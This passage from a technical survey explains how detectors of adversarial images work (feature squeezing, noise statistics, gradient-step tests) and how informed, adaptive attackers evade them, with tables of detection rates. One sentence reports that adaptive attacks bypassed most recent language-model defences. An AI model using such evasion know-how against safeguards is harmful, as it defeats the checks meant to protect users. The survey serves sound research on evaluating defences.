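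A high score here means the image is suspect. The detection rate is the share of adversarial images flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary images flagged. Xu and colleagues tried about ten attacks per dataset, each on 100 images, and assumed the attacker did not know about the detector.

| Data | Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
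| CIFAR-10 | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

Detection is much easier on digits than on photographs. Squeezing a black-and-white digit barely affects the prediction, so a score of 0.003 is already suspicious. Squeezing a photograph can change the prediction even when the image is clean. About one clean CIFAR-10 image in twenty scores above the threshold of 1.14, and the median filter alone lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 points. A threshold that high misses many adversarial images. In a two-class problem, for example, an image whose top probability falls from 90% to 45% after smoothing changes its label but scores only 0.9.

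The detection rate also varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught every image altered by some of Carlini and Wagner's attacks but only 21% of those altered by the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that ODIN runs in reverse. On ImageNet, it caught 43% of the fast gradient sign images. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes larger changes than their squeezers can undo.

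### The noise statistic

Roth and colleagues add random noise to an image many times and measure which way the logits drift. For an image x that the network assigns to class y, they compute for every rival class z

g_z(x) = average over noise η of [f_z(x + η) − f_y(x + η)] − [f_z(x) − f_y(x)]

This is the average amount by which noise raises the score of class z relative to that of class y. The shift is larger for some pairs of classes than for others, even in clean images, so the detector standardises g_z with the mean and standard deviation for the same pair on clean training images. It flags the image if the standardised value exceeds the threshold for any class z other than y. The thresholds limit the false alarm rate, for instance to 1%.

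Suppose the network classifies an image as "cat", and noise raises the "dog" logit relative to "cat" by 2.0 on average. If the same noise raises it by 0.4 on average for clean cat images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised value is 3.2. If the "truck" logit rises by 0.5 relative to "cat", and clean cat images have the same mean and standard deviation for "truck", its standardised value is 0.2. With a threshold of 2.5, the detector flags the image and can also identify "dog" as the likely original class.

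The ROSS detector, described earlier, measures how widely a score scatters under noise. The statistic of Roth and colleagues instead measures consistent drift towards one class, which is more specific to the effect of an attack.

The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against an iterative attack that could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The test was then repeated with an attacker who knew about the noise and looked for changes that worked on average over 100 noisy copies of the image.

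| CIFAR-10 network | Detected, unaware attacker | False positives | Detected, aware attacker | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.1% | 0.2% | 71.4% | 4.5% |
| Seven-layer network | 95.0% | 0.8% | 75.5% | 2.8% |
| Four-layer network | 93.8% | 1.4% | 81.3% | 4.1% |

On five ImageNet networks, the detection rate against the unaware attacker was at least 99.6%, with false positive rates between 0.3% and 1.9%. Roth and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the statistics to predict the original label. It raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy on adversarial images from 2.6% to 92.7% and barely reduced its accuracy on clean ones. Against the aware attacker, accuracy with this correction was 56.0%.

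They wrote that even an attacker aware of the defence could not evade the detector, but in their own table more than a quarter of the aware attacker's images got past the test on the best classifier. They had also tried other attacks, including one aimed directly at the statistic, and found that averaging over noise was the most effective.

### Combining noise with gradient steps

Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, accepted that a noise test alone would fail, because an attacker can look for an image that keeps its wrong label under noise. Such an image has to lie deep inside the region of the wrong class. Theoretical work suggests that in thousands of dimensions almost every natural image is close to a boundary with every other class, although random noise rarely pushes it in the right direction to cross one. An image whose label survives both noise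 and a deliberate search for a nearby boundary would therefore be unnatural.

Their detector makes three measurements.

1. Add Gaussian noise and measure how much the class probabilities change.
2. Count how many gradient steps it takes to turn the prediction into a randomly chosen other class.
3. Count how many steps it takes to turn it into any other class at all.

It rejects an image if any of the three numbers is too large. The gradient-step tests thus reject images whose label is too hard to change. PRO, the detector that lowers confidence step by step, does the opposite and flags an image as unfamiliar if the network's confidence falls easily. The two are compatible because PRO is meant to detect images that the network never learned, while the method of Yu and colleagues is meant to detect images that someone has pushed too far into a class.

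In the ImageNet experiments, the attacker knew all three measurements and could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to leave visible traces. The table gives detection rates for one family of attacks when each detector falsely flags 20% of clean images.

| Attacker's step size | Noise test alone | Steps to a chosen class alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|
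| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 61.2% |

As Yu and colleagues predicted, the more successfully the attacker passes the noise test, the more often the gradient-step test catches the image. The last test, which counts the steps to any other class, caught almost nothing in these attacks.

A worst case of 49% is modest, because flagging images at random would catch 20%. With the false positive rate at 10%, the worst case was 26.4%. On CIFAR-10 the corresponding worst cases were 37.4% and 18.7%, and Yu and colleagues advise against using the detector there. The CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet one, and its natural images probably lie further from the decision boundaries because they have fewer dimensions. The test is also slow, taking about five seconds for an ordinary ImageNet image. Nearly all of that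 time went to the measurement that caught almost nothing, although Yu and colleagues consider it crucial against attacks with no particular target class.

### Why knowing the test is enough

A detector of this kind computes one or a few numbers and compares them with thresholds. An attacker who knows which numbers it computes and what the thresholds are can search for an image that fools the classifier and also passes the detector. The detector adds one more condition to the search, and the attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values to meet it.

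In a linear approximation, evading the detector as well as the classifier may take little extra distortion. Suppose the smallest change that fools the classifier has length 1 but makes the detector's score too high, and a further change of length 0.5, at a right angle to the first, brings the score back down. By Pythagoras' theorem, the combined change has length 1.12, so the attacker needs only 12% more distortion. The attacker needs much more only if the two directions oppose each other, so that every step that lowers the detector's score undoes part of the attack. Yu and colleagues tried to create this kind of conflict between their own tests.

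An attacker can overcome both rounding and random noise. Rounding has no useful gradient, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation. Noise makes the detector's output vary, but the attacker can optimize for average success over the noise.

### Ten detectors and their ensembles

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. They distinguished three attackers: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows the method but not the trained detector or its exact training data.

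Six of the ten detectors did markedly worse than previously believed, even against an attacker who didn't know a detector was in use, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original papers had. One detector, a small network attached to an inner layer of the classifier, caught 99% of images from simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against the stronger attack, it caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean images.

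Against the attacker who knew everything, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. One method gives the classifier an extra class, "adversarial", and trains it on altered digits. This method caught 98.5% of the attacks made without knowledge of it. Attacks that took it into account always succeeded, and their average L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Keeping the detector secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained one copy on half the data, designed their images against it, and fooled a second copy trained on the other half 98% of the time.

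Some apparent signs of tampering turned out to be artifacts of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who introduced the MSP baseline, had found that adversarial digits have unusual coefficients on the last principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border pixels, which are nearly always exactly zero in MNIST and slightly above zero after an attack. They found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on CIFAR-10.

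The quality of the attack matters as much as the attacker's knowledge. One of the ten detectors switches off random units in the network and flags an image if the predictions disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed because of how they had combined the two goals in a single objective, and the detector still caught 60% of the images. Roth and colleagues report that a better objective reduced the detection rate on CIFAR-10 to 2%.

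He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak detectors could make a strong one. They combined three detectors from Carlini and Wagner's list and flagged an image if any of the three did. The distortion needed to evade detection on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still invisible. One reason is that images designed to fool one detector can also fool another. Images designed against the detector attached to an inner layer also fooled a density-based detector 92% of the time, though images designed against the density-based detector fooled the inner-layer detector only 18% of the time.

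They also attacked feature squeezing, which is itself a combination. The table compares the detectors' results against an attacker who doesn't know about the detector and one who does. The last three rows come from Yu and colleagues, who fixed the false positive rate at 10%.

| Detector and data | Unaware attacker | Informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% detected | Attack always succeeded |
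| Random units switched off, CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | 2% detected |
| Feature squeezing, MNIST | 98.8% accuracy | Evaded for every image tried |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 87.5% accuracy | Evaded for every image tried |
| Feature squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% detected | 0.8% to 2.1% detected |
| Feature squeezing, ImageNet | 73.7% detected | At most 0.2% detected |
| Density and random units, CIFAR-10 | 58.7% detected | 0.9% to 9.0% detected |

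In He and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the adversarial images had an average squeezing score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean originals. A lower score is meant to indicate a more natural image, so by this measure the adversarial images looked more natural on average than the originals.

Feature squeezing could also fail against attacks that were not designed to evade it. When Yu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value on ImageNet, feature squeezing detected 2% of the images from one such attack. Their own combined test detected 67.8% of the same images.

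### How the defenders replied

Xu and colleagues reran He and colleagues' attack on MNIST against their own final detector. It succeeded on 68% of images, down from all of them, and on 44% or 24% when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. They attributed the drop to a different network and a much lower threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. They also objected that the attack could change pixels without limit, which often produced images that people would find suspicious or unrecognisable. With the change capped at 0.3 per pixel value, a common limit for MNIST, the attack succeeded on at most 1% of images.

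The objection about unlimited changes is fair for the digits but weaker for photographs. On MNIST, He and colleagues needed an average distortion of 4.76, compared with 1.38 for an unprotected network. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 can't carry them across the 1-bit filter's rounding cutoff of 0.5. Colour photographs lack this margin, and on CIFAR-10 the average distortion was only 0.601. The average score there was 0.168, far below the threshold of 1.14 that Xu and colleagues later used. The comparison isn't exact, because the final CIFAR-10 detector of Xu and colleagues has an additional filter that He and colleagues did not attack.

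Xu and colleagues also suggested making the squeezers unpredictable. When they drew the cutoff of the 1-bit filter at random, the attack's success rate with no limit on the changes fell from 68% to 17%. An attacker who prepared for several cutoffs at once raised it to about 47%, but with larger changes. They described feature squeezing as an obstacle to attackers and did not claim it was immune to adaptation. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already cautioned that success against existing attacks does not rule out effective new ones. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), other researchers soon broke the method with a stronger attack.

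The noise statistic was also bypassed within months of its publication, in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) by Hosseini and colleagues. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes another attack, which used a standard iterative method with an objective written for this test. It repeats the critics' diagnosis that the test rests on the common misconception that detecting certain adversarial examples means detecting all of them. Images that ordinary attacks produce show the drift towards the original class, but other images can fool the classifier without showing it.

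### The standard that resulted

By 2019 most defenders tested their methods against informed attackers, as Roth and colleagues and Yu and colleagues had done. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that this wasn't enough. They circumvented all thirteen defences they examined from recent machine-learning conferences, each of which had been published with some attempt at an adaptive evaluation. The thirteen included both the noise statistic and the combined noise and gradient-step test. The 71.4% and 49% above are therefore the defenders' estimates against the best attack they had found, and a better attack existed in both cases.

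Tramèr and colleagues found no single strategy that would have worked against all thirteen defences. They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because an attacker has to tailor each one carefully to the defence. Surviving a standard collection of attacks is therefore only weak evidence that a defence is robust.

This work led to several rules for evaluating defences. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing on more than MNIST and reporting false positives along with detections. According to He and colleagues, the attack should also be a strong iterative one, since one-step attacks can fail where others succeed. The most demanding rule is that researchers should try seriously to break their own defence with an attack designed for it. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) credits the guidelines of Tramèr and colleagues with reducing the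 number of weak defences that gain attention, and counts adversarial training among the few defences that have kept any advantage under such testing.

Defences for language models have done no better. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass most of the twelve recent defences they examined.

### Optimised inputs and out-of-distribution scores

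Scores designed for out-of-distribution detection have the same weakness, because an attacker can also calculate them and push them in either direction. Attacks on CIFAR images commonly allow changes of 4/255 per pixel value, about eleven times ODIN's step. In the earlier example, ODIN's step raised the logit gap by about 2.2, so the attacker's would raise it by about 24 to first order. The real gain would be smaller, since the slopes change along the way, but the gap that separates familiar from unfamiliar images is often below 10. ODIN's step can't restore that difference once an attacker has erased it.

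The results of the attacks by Stoica and colleagues, described earlier, are consistent with this. ODIN did far worse than guessing on CIFAR-100 whether the attacks lowered the scores of familiar images or raised those of unfamiliar ones, so it usually scored unfamiliar images higher than familiar ones.

Measuring distance in feature space does not guarantee protection either. One of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study estimates how densely the training images surround an input's feature vector, much as a nearest-neighbour detector does. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial version of an image had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, although the attack did not try to fool the detector. The detector was harder to evade on MNIST, where evasion raised the average distortion from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. The gradient norms that Lee, Prabhushankar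 and AlRegib use to detect adversarial images would also have to withstand an attacker who knows about the detector before their detection rates could count as evidence of security.

How much this matters depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from. Nobody has optimised an unaltered photograph of a fox against the detector, so the benchmark results in the previous sections are still the relevant evidence for such images. But people profit from getting inputs past a spam filter or a malware scanner, so an AUROC measured on unaltered images is weak evidence of how well a detector will work on the inputs these systems receive.
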